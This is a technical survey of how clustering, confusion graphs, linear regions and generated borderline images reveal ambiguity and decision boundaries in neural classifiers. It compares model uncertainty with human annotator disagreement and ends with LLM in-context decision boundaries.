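The last-layer vectors feed the classifier directly, so some of the purity by predicted label is expected. Similar vectors get similar scores, so a tight cluster gets a single label unless it lies across the boundary. One lens even sorted the tweets along the line from the average non-offensive vector to the average offensive one.

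However, a layer that feeds the classifier directly may still not produce pure components. The hidden layer of the two-line network feeds the score directly, but if the sums are spread evenly from 0 to 2, its representations form one unbroken path, and a density-based clustering has no gap where it could divide the path. Mapper would join the whole path into one component, with half its inputs in each class. Components can be highly pure only if few representations lie near the boundary.

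Rair and colleagues repeated the analysis on five other language models, and the results for the 3–2 tweets vary widely:

| Model | Components pure by predicted label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 98.0% | 61.5% |
| DeBERTa-Base | 88.4% | 60.2% |
| MiniLM | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| E5-Base | 78.3% | 61.2% |
| DistilBERT | 62.8% | 60.6% |
| BERT-Base | 59.2% | 60.7% |

The paper's main text describes the purity of the other models as near-perfect, but these figures from its appendix contradict that. The figures also weaken the objection, because all six models answered about equally well and all six sets of vectors fed a classifier directly, yet only RoBERTa-Large had almost no mixed components. Its training seems to have left almost no vectors between the groups for its two answers, much as the density peaks in ResNet-152 separated near the output.

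The noise rule could also have raised the purity. Under two of the lenses, HDBSCAN left out about 26% of the 3–2 tweets, and Rair and colleagues think it was more likely to leave out tweets near the boundary. But under two other lenses it left out only 4% and 6%, and every component was still at least 90% pure. Running Mapper on earlier layers, which do not feed the classifier directly, would test the objection better.

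### Do models hesitate where people disagree?

For image classifiers, Singh and Pakrashi found only weak to moderate correlations between small margins and disagreement among people. For text, the relationship depends on the model and on how one measures its uncertainty. If small margins reliably marked the inputs that divide people, a developer could find those inputs without collecting votes.

*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) compares a commercial model's uncertainty with human disagreement on 142,658 online comments. Each comment was labeled with the share of human raters who had called it toxic, and the model returned a probability p that it was toxic. Yadav measured the model's uncertainty as 1 − |2p − 1|, which is one minus the gap between the two class probabilities. Its rank correlation with human disagreement was −0.04. For example, the model gave a probability of 0.96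 to a sarcastic comment that only 30% of raters considered toxic.

Yadav then asked the model about six narrower properties, such as threats, insults and obscenity. The average uncertainty of the six answers had a correlation of 0.60 with human disagreement. The advantage was much smaller on another sample of 435 comments, where the probability of ranking a strongly contested comment above a less contested one rose only from 0.56 to 0.61. Specialist toxicity classifiers tracked disagreement better without the extra questions, reaching up to 0.77, although some were trained on the same collection of comments.

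*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared the labels that 13 large language models gave to texts that people had also labelled. The models disagreed with one another much more on texts that two human coders had labelled differently. Most models were also more likely to change their answers on these texts when the prompt changed slightly. The disagreement between models is compatible with Yadav's result, because each model can be confident in a different answer. Singh and Pakrashi gained only a little from comparing eight image classifiers, possibly because all eight had learned from the same labels.

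People can also disagree confidently. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), annotators judged whether a statement followed from a text or an image, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Confidence was highest when everyone agreed but stayed fairly high when they disagreed, so a 3–2 vote can come from five people who are all sure of their answers.

A model that classifies a contested tweet with 97% confidence behaves like one of those five people. A user sees only this answer, with no sign that others would disagree. If the model's probability is meant to represent a population of readers, it should be near 0.6 for a tweet that 60% of them find offensive.

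People also tend to disagree over particular pairs of classes. In Singh and Pakrashi's data, people who disagreed about an animal were often split between deer and horse, or between cat and dog. For facial expressions, they were often split between sadness and a neutral face. The classifiers that disagreed did so over largely the same pairs. Looking at pairs of classes can therefore reveal a shared ambiguity even if the margins of single inputs do not.

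### From confusion matrices to communities of classes

*The Confusion is Real* (Fröhlich, Heinlein et al., 2026) introduces GRAPHIC, a method that maps these pairs at each layer. GRAPHIC trains a linear probe on a layer's representations and applies the probe to unseen images. The results form a confusion matrix C, in which Cᵢⱼ is the share of images from class i that the probe assigns to class j. GRAPHIC then removes the correct answers and draws the rest as a graph, in which each class is a node and the arrow from i to j has weight Cᵢⱼ.

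The probe can learn from either of two sets of labels:

- With the true labels, it shows how well a flat boundary at that layer can separate the classes.
- With the network's own predictions, it imitates the network using only the information at that layer. Fröhlich and colleagues prefer this version for studying what the network has learned.

A probe can be trained on the classifier's predictions or on the true labels. In both cases, the confusion matrix compares the probe's outputs with the true classes. The choice of training labels matters most early in the classifier's training. After one pass through the data, a ResNet-50 classifier was only 3% accurate on CIFAR-100 and assigned many images to "computer keyboard", "sea" or "possum". A probe trained on its predictions also assigns many images to these classes, while a probe trained on the true labels does not.

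A community is a set of classes that the probe confuses with one another more often than their overall error rates would suggest. GRAPHIC looks for the division into communities with the highest modularity,

Q = (1/t) Σ (Cᵢⱼ − outᵢ · inⱼ / t).

The sum covers all ordered pairs of classes in the same community. outᵢ is the total weight of the arrows leaving class i, inⱼ is the total weight of those entering class j, and t is the total weight in the graph. The subtracted term is the weight expected if errors did not depend on communities. Suppose a network confuses maples only with oaks and boys only with girls, with the same total error in each pair. Treating the pairs as two communities gives Q = 0.5, while putting all four classes together gives 0. The algorithm determines the number of communities automatically.

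When ResNet-50 finished training with 70% accuracy, its communities included people, trees and several groups of animals. These communities matched CIFAR-100's official categories only loosely, partly because those categories divide mammals into small, medium-sized and other types.

### Flatfish, trees and people

At the second of four layers in ResNet-50, the probe often assigned pictures of flatfish to the class "man", but rarely assigned pictures of men to the class "flatfish". At this layer, the flatfish class also belonged to the community of people. Many flatfish pictures show anglers holding up their catch, so they contain both a man and a fish, but the label names only the fish.

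This link was much weaker in the last layer, where flatfish no longer belonged to the community of people. An earlier method called Confusion Graph missed the link because it examines only the final predictions and keeps only the strongest confusions. A confusion at layer 2 shows that a flat boundary cannot separate the pictures at that layer, but later layers may still separate them before the final prediction.

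ResNet-50 also often classified maples as oaks. In CIFAR-100, most maples have red or yellow autumn leaves and most oaks are green, so Fröhlich and colleagues changed the leaf colour in ten pictures to test their explanation of this confusion.

| Pictures | New leaf colour | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Three maples in autumn colours | Green | Two changed to "oak" and one to "willow" |
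| Two green maples | Autumn colours | One changed from "oak" to "maple"; the other stayed "maple", with its probability rising from 14.6% to 15.7% |
| Five oaks | Autumn colours | Two changed to "maple"; three stayed "oak", but with a higher probability of "maple" |

The predicted class changed for six of the ten pictures, and the network's output moved in the direction expected from the explanation for all ten. The edits show that colour affects the network's answers, but ten pictures are too few to estimate how strongly it relies on colour across the dataset. A botanist could still tell a green maple from an oak, at least in a sharper photograph, so this ambiguity comes largely from the cue the network learned.

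The third group of confusions was among the classes man, woman, boy, girl and baby. Fröhlich and colleagues asked 31 people aged 21 to 66 to label validation images from these classes, using five questionnaires of 100 questions each. People made fewer errors than the network, but they also tended to confuse boys, girls and babies. The classes have no clear age limits, the images are only 32 pixels wide, and some show an adult holding a baby.

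A third of the questions repeated an earlier image, and people gave the same answer only 83% of the time. Careless clicks explain little of this inconsistency, since participants who reviewed 100 of their answers found at most two. For one picture of a boy, 71% of the participants changed their answer. This ambiguity also exists within a single person, unlike the confident disagreement in *In the Eye of the Beholder*.

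The human and network graphs can both have a strong link between "boy" and "girl" even if people and the network misjudge different pictures, so only an image-by-image comparison would show whether they share the same difficulty. The graphs already show one difference, which is that the network confused women and girls in both directions, whereas people often mistook girls for women but seldom women for girls. Fröhlich and colleagues suggest that the network associates women with bikinis, which many women in the dataset wear, but they did not test this by editing pictures.

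In a larger dataset, Tiny ImageNet, some confusions came from the class definitions. A vision transformer often classified convertibles as sports cars, and many of the pictures labelled "sports car" show convertibles. It also confused tabby cats with Egyptian cats. Tabby is a coat pattern, not a breed, and many of the Egyptian cats have it.

### Prototypes of borderline images

Real datasets may contain few inputs near a given boundary. Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Patterns in Ambiguity*, therefore generate such inputs for classifiers with two classes:

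1. Train an image generator to satisfy two goals at once. A second network, which tries to tell generated images from real ones, pushes it towards realism. An extra penalty, proportional to the distance of the classifier's score from 0.5, pushes it towards the boundary.
2. Generate 15,000 images and keep those with a score within 0.1 of 0.5.
3. Take the kept images' representations from the classifier's second-to-last layer, compress them with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbours together, and cluster them with a Gaussian mixture model.
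4. Choose each cluster's medoid, the image with the smallest total distance to the others, as its prototype.

They tested the method on 15 small networks, three for each of five pairs of similar classes, such as the digits 7 and 1, or dresses and tops. The filter in step 2 discarded 86% of the images on average, leaving about 2,100 of every 15,000.

The remaining images were much less realistic. Gomes and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for more realistic ones. The distance rose by an average of 250 points after filtering. Some increase is unavoidable, because ambiguous images differ from typical ones even when they look natural, but it need not be this large. Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues later used a modified generator in *Hubris Benchmarking with AmbiGANs* to produce ambiguous images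 with distances of only 18 to 34, though for mostly different pairs of classes.

The clusters were only moderately distinct. Gomes and colleagues measured their separation with the silhouette score, which is (b − a)/max(a, b) for each image, where a is its average distance to the other images in its own cluster and b is its average distance to those in the nearest other cluster. Scores near 1 indicate well-separated clusters, and scores near 0 indicate overlap. The average score for each of the 15 networks was between 0.26 and 0.52. These averages are biased upward, because the researchers tuned both the compression and the number of clusters to maximise them. The chosen number of clusters also varied between 3 and 15 without a clear pattern, so it is not a reliable count of the kinds of ambiguity near a boundary.

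The clearest example came from a network that distinguished 7s from 1s. Its prototypes differed mainly in rotation, and all lacked part of the 7's top stroke. According to GradientSHAP, an attribution method, the top corner and middle line supported "7", while central pixels supported "1". Gomes and colleagues conclude that the network has difficulty with the top stroke.

However, a 7 without its top stroke looks like a 1 to people too, so confusing the two may not be a weakness of this network. The pattern could also come from the generator, which may have learned only one way to produce borderline digits. Erasing the same part of the stroke from ordinary 7s would test whether the network's prediction depends on that part.

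### Are borderline images ambiguous to people?

An image on a network's boundary can be a bad image rather than an ambiguous one. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) describes a manual search through 300 images on which a model was highly uncertain, from which the researchers picked only 18 as the most ambiguous. The other 282 did not look truly ambiguous, and some were not valid images of any class.

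Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, showed people digits generated on the boundaries of neural networks. Some images made one network give high probabilities to two digits, and others made two networks give confident but different answers. Another model, trained on human judgements, filtered out images that did not look like digits. After excluding inattentive participants, Wei and colleagues had 116,715 answers from 246 people about 19,943 images.

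People were nearly unanimous on about half of the images. They may have disagreed less on the other half than this split suggests, because each image had only about six answers and one stray answer counted as variation. People were most divided between 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9. This supports the view that 7s without a full top stroke are ambiguous to people as well as to the network.

Before training on the human answers, a small VGG network's uncertainty had a rank correlation of only 0.08 with human disagreement. The correlation was probably low partly because the images were selected from narrow ranges of network uncertainty. After training on the answers, the correlation on new images was 0.74, so the network could learn where people disagree, although its original training had not taught it this.

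Images near one network's decision boundary may not be near another's. Teixeira and colleagues tried to generate images that would be ambiguous to any classifier, using the average score of 50 small networks. They tested two larger models, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, on ambiguous digits, clothing and chest X-rays. The average probability of the top class was about 98% for ConvNeXt and between 83% and 91% for the transformer.

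They interpret this as overconfidence, but no people labelled the images, so the images might have been clear to the larger models. The average can also be misleading. If 25 of the small networks are certain of one class and 25 are certain of the other, their average score is 0.5 although none is uncertain. A panel of human raters would help to distinguish overconfidence in the larger models from errors in the smaller ones.

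### What each method counts as ambiguous

The three methods can disagree about the same input because they start from different definitions.

| Method | What counts as ambiguous | What it groups | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper, as used on the tweets | An input on which annotators split | Inputs with connected representations | Contested inputs with only one recorded vote |
| GRAPHIC | A pair of classes that a probe mixes up | Classes | Near-ties that still get the correct answer |
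| Borderline prototypes | An image with a score near 0.5 | Generated images with similar representations | Contested inputs that the model answers confidently |

The tweet about Florida's governor counts as ambiguous in the Mapper study because annotators split 3–2 on it, but the model's 96.4% confidence means it would fail the filter for borderline images. GRAPHIC would count it as an error without recording that two annotators agreed with the model. A distorted digit with a score of 0.5 passes the borderline filter even if every person reads it the same way.

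### What a developer could change

The remedy depends on the cause of the ambiguity. For the maples and oaks, Fröhlich and colleagues recommend a dataset with trees from every season, so that colour no longer predicts the species. Recolouring the test images again after retraining would show whether the network still relied on colour.

More images would not help a model separate tabby cats from Egyptian cats, because one animal can correctly have both labels. A developer could redefine the classes, merge them or allow several labels per image. Allowing several labels would also suit images that show an angler with a flatfish. The classes for people need explicit age limits, and even then the images may be too small for anyone to judge a person's age.

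For the offensive tweets, the developer could train on vote shares instead of majority labels. A tweet with a 3–2 vote would then have a target of 0.6, and the model would no longer learn to treat it like a unanimous one. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that networks can learn such information, but training this way requires several votes on each input.

Gomes and colleagues suggest three uses for borderline prototypes. Developers could label them and add them to the training data, train the model to decline to answer similar inputs, or list them in the model's documentation as cases where it is unreliable. Labelling makes sense only if people can recognise the image. If they disagree about whether it shows a 1 or a 7, forcing a choice would move the boundary without making it more accurate. If the image is noise, it is better for the model to decline to answer.

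A model that can decline also needs a rule for which inputs to pass to a person, and the most contested inputs are not always the right ones. Suppose leaving a toxic comment online has a loss of 4 and removing a harmless one has a loss of 1. If half the raters call a comment toxic, disagreement is at its highest, but the decision is easy because leaving the comment has an expected loss of 2 and removing it only 0.5. If 20% call it toxic, most raters agree, but the decision is a tie because both actions have an expected loss of 0.8. In Yadav's tests, the averaged uncertainty from the six narrower questions was better at finding comments that divided people, while the model's own confidence was better at reducing the loss from its decisions.

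## Do the clusters reflect how the network decides?

Clusters show where representations are dense, but the decision boundary depends only on the model's scores. The borders between clusters can coincide with the decision boundary, and often do near a network's output, but clustering the representations alone can't show whether they do.

### Density and the decision boundary

Suppose a classifier takes a single number x, computes the score x − 20, and assigns class 1 when the score is positive. Its dataset has 300 inputs:

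- 100 lie evenly between −1 and 1.
- 100 lie evenly between 9 and 11.
- 50 are at 19.9 and 50 are at 20.1.

With k = 3, k-means puts its centres at 0, 10 and 20. The inputs around 0 and those around 10 form separate clusters, although both groups belong to class 0 and no boundary runs between them. The inputs at 19.9 and 20.1 form one cluster, which the boundary cuts in half. A user who knows only an input's cluster can predict the class correctly for at most 250 of the 300 inputs, or 83%.

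Adding a few clusters doesn't help. Separating 19.9 from 20.1 would reduce the total squared distance by only 1, and subdividing the wider groups around 0 and 10 can reduce it more. Even if k-means always finds the best arrangement, no cluster border appears at 20 until k reaches 10.

Moving the boundary from 20 to 5 would change the class of half the inputs without changing any cluster. The same can happen in a hidden layer, because its clusters depend on the layers up to that point, while the boundary depends on the layers after it. Two networks with the same early layers but different later ones have identical clusters and different boundaries in that layer.

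A connected decision region can contain several clusters because density peaks and k-means use only the inputs in the dataset, while tests of connectedness follow paths through artificial inputs. In the example, class 0 is the whole line below 20, so a path from 0 to 10 never leaves it. The path passes through 5, where the dataset has no inputs.

Representations can cluster by class even in a network that has no decision boundary. Nguyen and Kornblith tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet without labels. Its clusters still recovered much of the class structure of four other image collections, especially where the classes were broad.

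Clusters match the network's decisions best when few inputs lie near the decision boundary, as with RoBERTa-Large, whose Mapper components are almost uniformly labelled. The match then depends on where the data fall, and new kinds of input could fall between the clusters.

### Layer, distance, number of clusters and projection

Nguyen and Kornblith found that the layer with the most accurate linear probe does not necessarily have the clearest clusters, so a user who picks a layer by one measure may get a poor result on the other.

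Distances within a layer are partly arbitrary. In the two-line network, multiplying h₂ by ten and dividing its weight in the score by ten stretches the hidden layer in one direction but changes no output. If the sums are spread evenly from 0 to 2, the border between two k-means clusters moves from a sum of 1.16 to 1.36. Since the network still computes the same function, neither border can be a property of its decisions.

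The clustering method also matters. Nguyen and Kornblith compared five methods on the last hidden layer of a VGG-16 trained on their 13 broad classes. Each class has four equally common subclasses, so purity cannot fall below 0.25.

| Method | Purity |
|---|---|
| k-means | 0.368 |
| Ward linkage | 0.368 |
| Complete linkage | 0.337 |
| Average linkage | 0.324 |
| Single linkage | 0.268 |

Ward linkage merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the total squared distance, so its agreement with k-means is unsurprising. Single linkage, the merging rule used in *HOLE*, barely exceeded the minimum. Scaling every representation to length one improved the clusters further, which suggests that the lengths varied for reasons unrelated to the subclasses.

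Starting points can also affect the result. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) compared three ways of initialising local components fitted to a language model's activations. The learned centres ended up an average of 144, 108 and 72 apart.

Projecting activations to fewer dimensions can remove all information about the class. Suppose a layer has two activations, u and v. The values of u are spread evenly from −10 to 10 in both classes, while v is 1 for class 1 and −1 for class 0. Principal component analysis keeps the directions of greatest variance, so its first component would be u. A plot of u alone would retain 97% of the variance, but the two classes would overlap completely.

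### Effects of architecture and training

Cluster quality also varies with design choices that have little to do with where the boundary lies. Nguyen and Kornblith added batch normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard mean and spread, to VGG-16. Subclass clusters became clearer in the intermediate layers, but the best score across all layers stayed the same and occurred in an earlier layer. Accuracy on the broad classes rose only from 86.3% to 86.6%.

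Replacing the usual cross-entropy loss with squared error also lowered cluster quality in the last few layers of a ResNet-50, but left it unchanged through most of the network. Squared error separates the labelled classes more strongly but left less visible structure within them. Nguyen and Kornblith suggest that it overfits to the labelled classes, which would erase differences within each class.

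The paper finds that vision transformers cluster less well than ResNets, but this may be due to weaker training rather than the architecture. Although the paper describes the networks as performing similarly, its appendix gives accuracies of 81.3% for the transformer and 92.2% for ResNet-50 on the 13 broad classes, and 72.6% and 88.3% on the version with randomly combined classes.

### Grouping inputs by linear region

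Using the network's linear regions can tie groups more closely to its computation. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) call these regions polytopes and identify each by its spline code, the on–off pattern of the units in the later layers. Neighbouring polytopes usually differ in a single unit, so the network applies nearly the same linear function in both. They treat a group of nearby polytopes with similar functions as the basic unit of meaning.

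Black and colleagues tested three predictions on InceptionV1, an image classifier, and GPT-2 small, a language model. They expected small regions of a layer to have a single meaning even where individual directions mix several meanings. Most of the clusters they found with HDBSCAN seemed to have one meaning, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA. Clustering the spline codes also grouped similar examples together, although the codes don't record how large the activations are. But a method for finding directions also found mostly ones with a single meaning in the same layers, so this result doesn't favour regions over directions.

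They also expected more polytope boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. To test this, they divided the number of code entries that differed between two images by the distance between the images' representations. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it became more robust in higher layers.

The results only partly supported the last prediction, that scaling a representation up or down would change its meaning where it crossed many polytope boundaries. Boundaries were densest between the representation and the origin, and became sparser as the representation grew. But the predicted class still changed often at large sizes, where there were few boundaries.

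The two-line network shows why this can happen. Its linear regions meet at sums of 0 and 1, but its decision boundaries are at 0.5 and 1.5, inside two of the regions. The inputs (0.2, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.4) have the same spline code but are in different classes. The input (0.6, 0.6) is in the same class as (0.4, 0.4) but has a different code. A code identifies which linear formula applies to an input, but not whether the formula gives a positive or negative score.

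Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, tested more directly whether moving between polytopes changes the output. They took two prompts, A and B, and recorded the representation of each prompt's last token after the first layer. They moved A's representation towards B's in 50 steps, ran the remaining layers after each step, and measured how far the final representation had moved from its original position.

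Along a path between two dissimilar prompts, the output barely changed at first, jumped near the middle, and then barely changed again. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the path crossed one boundary between two stable regions. In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer had opposite signs at the two ends of such a path. The model's gates are smooth, so a sign change only approximates a move to a new linear region, but most of these changes evidently made little difference to the output.

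The jumps were absent in untrained models and became sharper with training and with model size, which is good evidence that models learn the regions. The evidence that the regions correspond to meaning is weaker. When the prompts were similar, the output changed at a steady rate, and Janiak and colleagues infer that both prompts lay in the same region. But untrained models gave the same steady curve, which they interpret as a sign that those models have no regions. Because the curve shows change as a fraction of the total, a tiny steady change looks the same as a large one. The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was also smaller in larger Qwen2 models, and the Gemma models did not fit the general pattern.

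### k-means and sparse autoencoders

The inputs in a cluster can share several features, which clustering does not separate. Sparse autoencoders try to separate them by rebuilding each representation as a weighted sum of a few features from a large dictionary. k-means is close to the extreme case in which only one feature may be active and its weight is fixed.

A common measure for comparing the two is the share of variance explained,

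1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h is a representation, ĥ is its reconstruction and h̄ is the average representation. For k-means, ĥ is the nearest centre.

In an informal experiment on two layers of Pythia-70M, a small language model, k-means with about 4,000 or 16,000 centres explained 72–87% of the variance in representations of 512 numbers. Sparse autoencoders with as many features often explained 90% or more. A repeat on GPT-2 gave about 87% for k-means and 95% for an autoencoder with 32 active features. K-means does well considering how little it records, because it stores only which centre each input belongs to, whereas the autoencoder stores 32 features and their weights.

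The high figure for k-means does not show that the representations form natural clusters, because with thousands of centres, most points have one nearby anyway. A preliminary run on random data explained 70–85%, though the experimenter had not checked this figure. If that figure is right, the k-means result is almost no evidence about structure in the model.

Explained variance also doesn't measure relevance to the decision. In the earlier layer with activations u and v, k-means with k = 2 splits the inputs at u = 0. This split explains 73% of the variance, but each cluster contains equal numbers from both classes, so cluster membership predicts the class no better than chance. A more relevant test is to replace each representation with its reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and check how often the network's answer stays the same.

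The two methods become more alike when the dictionary is small. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses autoencoders with only 5 to 50 features to sort the sentences in language models' reasoning, and describes the result as effectively a form of clustering.

### Can activations alone show what the network uses?

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, raises a more general objection. It distinguishes features of the activations, which describe the data's statistical structure, from features of the model, which its later computations use. Methods that examine each layer in isolation are likely to find the former. The post gives several examples:

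- Every input (x, y) may lie on a complicated curve while the model treats x and y as independent. The curve appears in the activations, but the model doesn't use it.
- A layer may represent blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, while later layers read colour and shape separately. An autoencoder that favours few active features will find four objects instead of two properties.
- Ten hidden units may together approximate x². Later layers use only the one combination of units that gives x², but nothing in the activations distinguishes it from the nine directions at right angles to it.

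k-means with four clusters would make the same choice as the autoencoder in the example of coloured shapes. Its clusters would predict the output perfectly and still misdescribe how the later layers read the representation.

Nguyen and Kornblith cite work in which k-means clustering of a chest X-ray network's representations found a large group of collapsed-lung cases with chest drains. Doctors insert the drain to treat the condition, so a network that only detects drains is useless for diagnosis. But the cluster shows only that the network's representations distinguish these images. Erasing the drains from the images would show whether the network relies on them.

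One reply to the argument is that researchers can first find candidate features in the activations and then discard those that don't affect the output. Another is that a description in terms of "red square" and "red circle" remains useful because their effects add up to the effect of "red". The post's defenders answer that both replies rely on the later layers, as the argument requires. They concede that the argument is not conclusive, and the examples don't show how often activations are misleading in practice. Weights alone are also not enough, since the same weights can serve different tasks and don't show what the classes mean.

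Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, make a related point about ReLU networks, in which a later layer can map two separate groups of inputs to the same point. They propose analysing centroids instead of activations. A centroid here is the sum of the gradients of all the outputs of a chosen part of the network, not the centre of a cluster. It therefore describes what that part does to an input.

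To test this, they trained networks on clothing images in ten colours and varied how well colour predicted the class. They report that when colour was spurious, linear probes on centroids were less likely than probes on activations to identify it as a feature. However, adding the gradients can hide a feature that matters. If one class score is x and the other is −x, the boundary is at x = 0, but the two gradients cancel and the centroid is zero everywhere. The centroid also omits the constant in each linear formula, so it can't locate the boundary by itself.

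### Testing a cluster explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count clustering as falsifiable, because a user can test how well the clusters predict the model's behaviour, but not as a causal explanation, because it doesn't identify the steps that lead to an output. Predictive tests are enough for a user who wants only a summary of the network's answers, but showing that the network uses the clusters also requires an intervention.

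Repeating the analysis with new random seeds shows how far the clusters depend on chance. Changing only the k-means seed tests whether the algorithm gives stable clusters, while retraining the network tests whether similar networks organise their inputs in the same way. When Nguyen and Kornblith compared retrained networks, the images were grouped differently from one network to another. They clustered with Ward linkage, which has no random start, so the differences came from the networks. These clusters could still be real features of each network, but a description of one network's clusters would not apply to another's.

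Comparing clusters with controls, such as an untrained network or random groups, shows how much structure would appear anyway. Even an untrained ResNet-152 had dozens of density peaks. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) compared its clusters of words in context from Pythia-70M with features from sparse autoencoders. It found 259 features that were active in at least 80% of the sampled members of a matching cluster. In random clusters, nearly all of these features were active less than 5% of the time. The clusters are therefore far from arbitrary, although two methods could both find structure that the model doesn't use.

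The clusters should be more faithful on held-out inputs than the two baselines missing from the hair-colour experiment, which are random centres and always predicting the network's most common answer. It also helps to report low-margin inputs separately, because an overall figure can hide errors near the boundary. In the example with the boundary at 20, three clusters predict 83% of the answers correctly overall, including all of those around 0 and 10 but only half of those near the boundary.

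An intervention moves an input's representation from one cluster towards another and runs the remaining layers. In the two-line network, the centres of clusters A and B are about (0.58, 0.01) and (1.58, 0.58). Adding the difference, (1, 0.57), to a representation in A changes the score by 1 − 2 × 0.57, or −0.14. Moving the representation the same distance in the direction to which the score is most sensitive changes the score by 2.6. The difference between these clusters therefore has little effect on the decision.

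Such a move can produce a representation that no input has. For example, the representation of the input (0.4, 0.4) moves from (0.8, 0) to (1.8, 0.57), but in this network h₂ is always 0.8 when h₁ is 1.8. Using a real input's representation avoids this problem, but if the whole layer is replaced, the network gives its answer for that input, whatever the clusters are.

A better comparison uses many pairs of real inputs that are equally far apart, some in the same cluster and some in different ones. If the clusters reflect decisions, the output should change more between clusters than within them. Measuring the output along the path between each pair, as Janiak and colleagues did, would also show whether the change occurs at the cluster border.

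### Measuring the relevance of clusters to an output

*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of an output depends on particular clusters in two layers. It starts with layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that produced SpRAy's heatmaps. A walk is a route through the network that includes one unit per layer, and its relevance is the product of the shares that the units pass back along it. The relevances of all walks add up to 1. The joint relevance of two clusters is the total relevance of the walks that pass through both. If 60% of the relevance passes through a late cluster, and half of that also passes through an early one, their joint relevance is 0.3.

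Xiong and colleagues applied the method to VGG16. At each position in an image, a layer has a vector of activations, and they used k-means to group the positions by these vectors into eight clusters. They did this after the first and last of the network's five blocks, which gives 64 pairs of clusters. For a photograph of a goldfish, the most relevant pair covered the upper part of the fish, and the third most relevant covered the lower part. The second and fourth covered the background.

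To check the relevance scores, they removed the clusters and measured the change in the output. Let f be the original score for the correct class, and let f₋ₐ, f₋ᵦ and f₋ₐᵦ be the scores without cluster a, without cluster b and without both. The joint contribution is

f − f₋ₐ − f₋ᵦ + f₋ₐᵦ.

Suppose these scores are 10, 6, 7 and 5. Removing a lowers the score by 4 and removing b lowers it by 3, but removing both lowers it by only 5. The joint contribution is the overlap, 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. It would be zero if the two effects added up.

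The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and the joint contributions, averaged over 100 ImageNet photographs. The last column shows the same test with single channels instead of clusters.

| Method | Clusters | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Joint relevance | 0.399 | 0.528 |
| Change in output when both are removed | 0.344 | 0.043 |
| Sum of separate relevances | 0.332 | 0.001 |
| Sum of activations | 0.162 | 0.001 |

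Joint relevance has only a small advantage for clusters, and a correlation of 0.399 accounts for about 16% of the variation in the joint contributions. The simpler methods are also at a disadvantage, because they measure total importance while the test measures overlap. Still, activation size had the lowest correlation with the effect of removing clusters, which supports looking beyond activations.

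These clusters group positions within one photograph, so each result is a local explanation. A cluster path groups whole inputs, and a user can't remove a group of inputs from a network's computation. Clustering positions from many photographs would give each cluster the same meaning in every photograph. A user could then remove one cluster from all the photographs to test its effect across them.

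## What changes when the network is a large language model?

A large language model is also a classifier. Given a text, it scores every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary as a possible continuation, and it writes by using these scores to choose one token at a time. Margins and boundaries are therefore still defined for each choice. But a single answer can take thousands of choices, and the inputs are texts, which don't form a continuous space.

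### What counts as a tie

The simplest boundary is the set of prompts for which the two highest-scoring next tokens tie. Liang and colleagues extend the idea to whole outputs. The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. A prompt lies on the boundary if two different outputs share the highest probability.

The two definitions can disagree. Suppose a model begins its answer with "yes" with probability 0.6 and with "no" with probability 0.4. After "yes" it continues in one of two equally likely ways, and after "no" it always continues the same way. The most likely first token is "yes", but the most likely whole output begins with "no", because that output has probability 0.4 and the two that begin with "yes" have probability 0.3 each.

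With a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and a length of 32,768 tokens, a model has more than 10¹⁶⁹⁰⁰⁰ possible outputs, too many to list. Liang and colleagues instead sample K outputs and take the squared difference between the log-probabilities of the two most likely ones in the sample. If the comparison included every possible output, this number would be zero exactly on the boundary. With a sample, it can be wrong if either of the true top two is missing. Two wordings of the same answer also count as different outputs, so a near-tie may be between two phrasings rather than two decisions.

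Most studies avoid these problems by allowing only a few answers. They compare the scores of the answer letters for a multiple-choice question, or of the class names for a classification task. This gives an ordinary boundary between a few classes, but it ignores every other token, including any that scored higher.

### Boundaries set by examples in the prompt

In in-context learning, a model picks up a task from labelled examples in its prompt, without changing its parameters. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, mapped the model's decision boundaries in this setting. They generated points with two numerical features and two classes, which could be separated by a line or a circle or formed a pair of crescents. The prompt listed labelled points as text, followed by a new point for the model to classify. Repeating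 this for every point on a 50 × 50 grid took 2,500 queries per map.

*Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-Context Learning in Large Language Models* maps a model's decision boundary by giving it labeled examples in a prompt and having it classify a grid of points. The tests covered Llama and Mistral models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, along with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Even when a straight line separated the classes and the prompt contained 128 examples, the maps had irregular edges and fragmented regions. Yet accuracy on 100 held-out points rose with the number of examples, and for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B it rose about as fast as for two conventional classifiers. Accuracy could rise despite the irregular maps because the held-out points came from the same distribution as the examples, while the grid also covered areas with few examples, where errors barely affect accuracy.

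| Change | Effect on the boundary |
|---|---|
| Larger model | No clear gain in smoothness |
| From 8 to 256 examples | Higher accuracy, but still fragmented |
| Same 32 examples in a different order | A different boundary |
| Different class names | A different boundary |
| Weights stored in 4 bits instead of 8 | Changed predictions where the model was least certain |
| Fine-tuning on the prompt's own examples | Still irregular |
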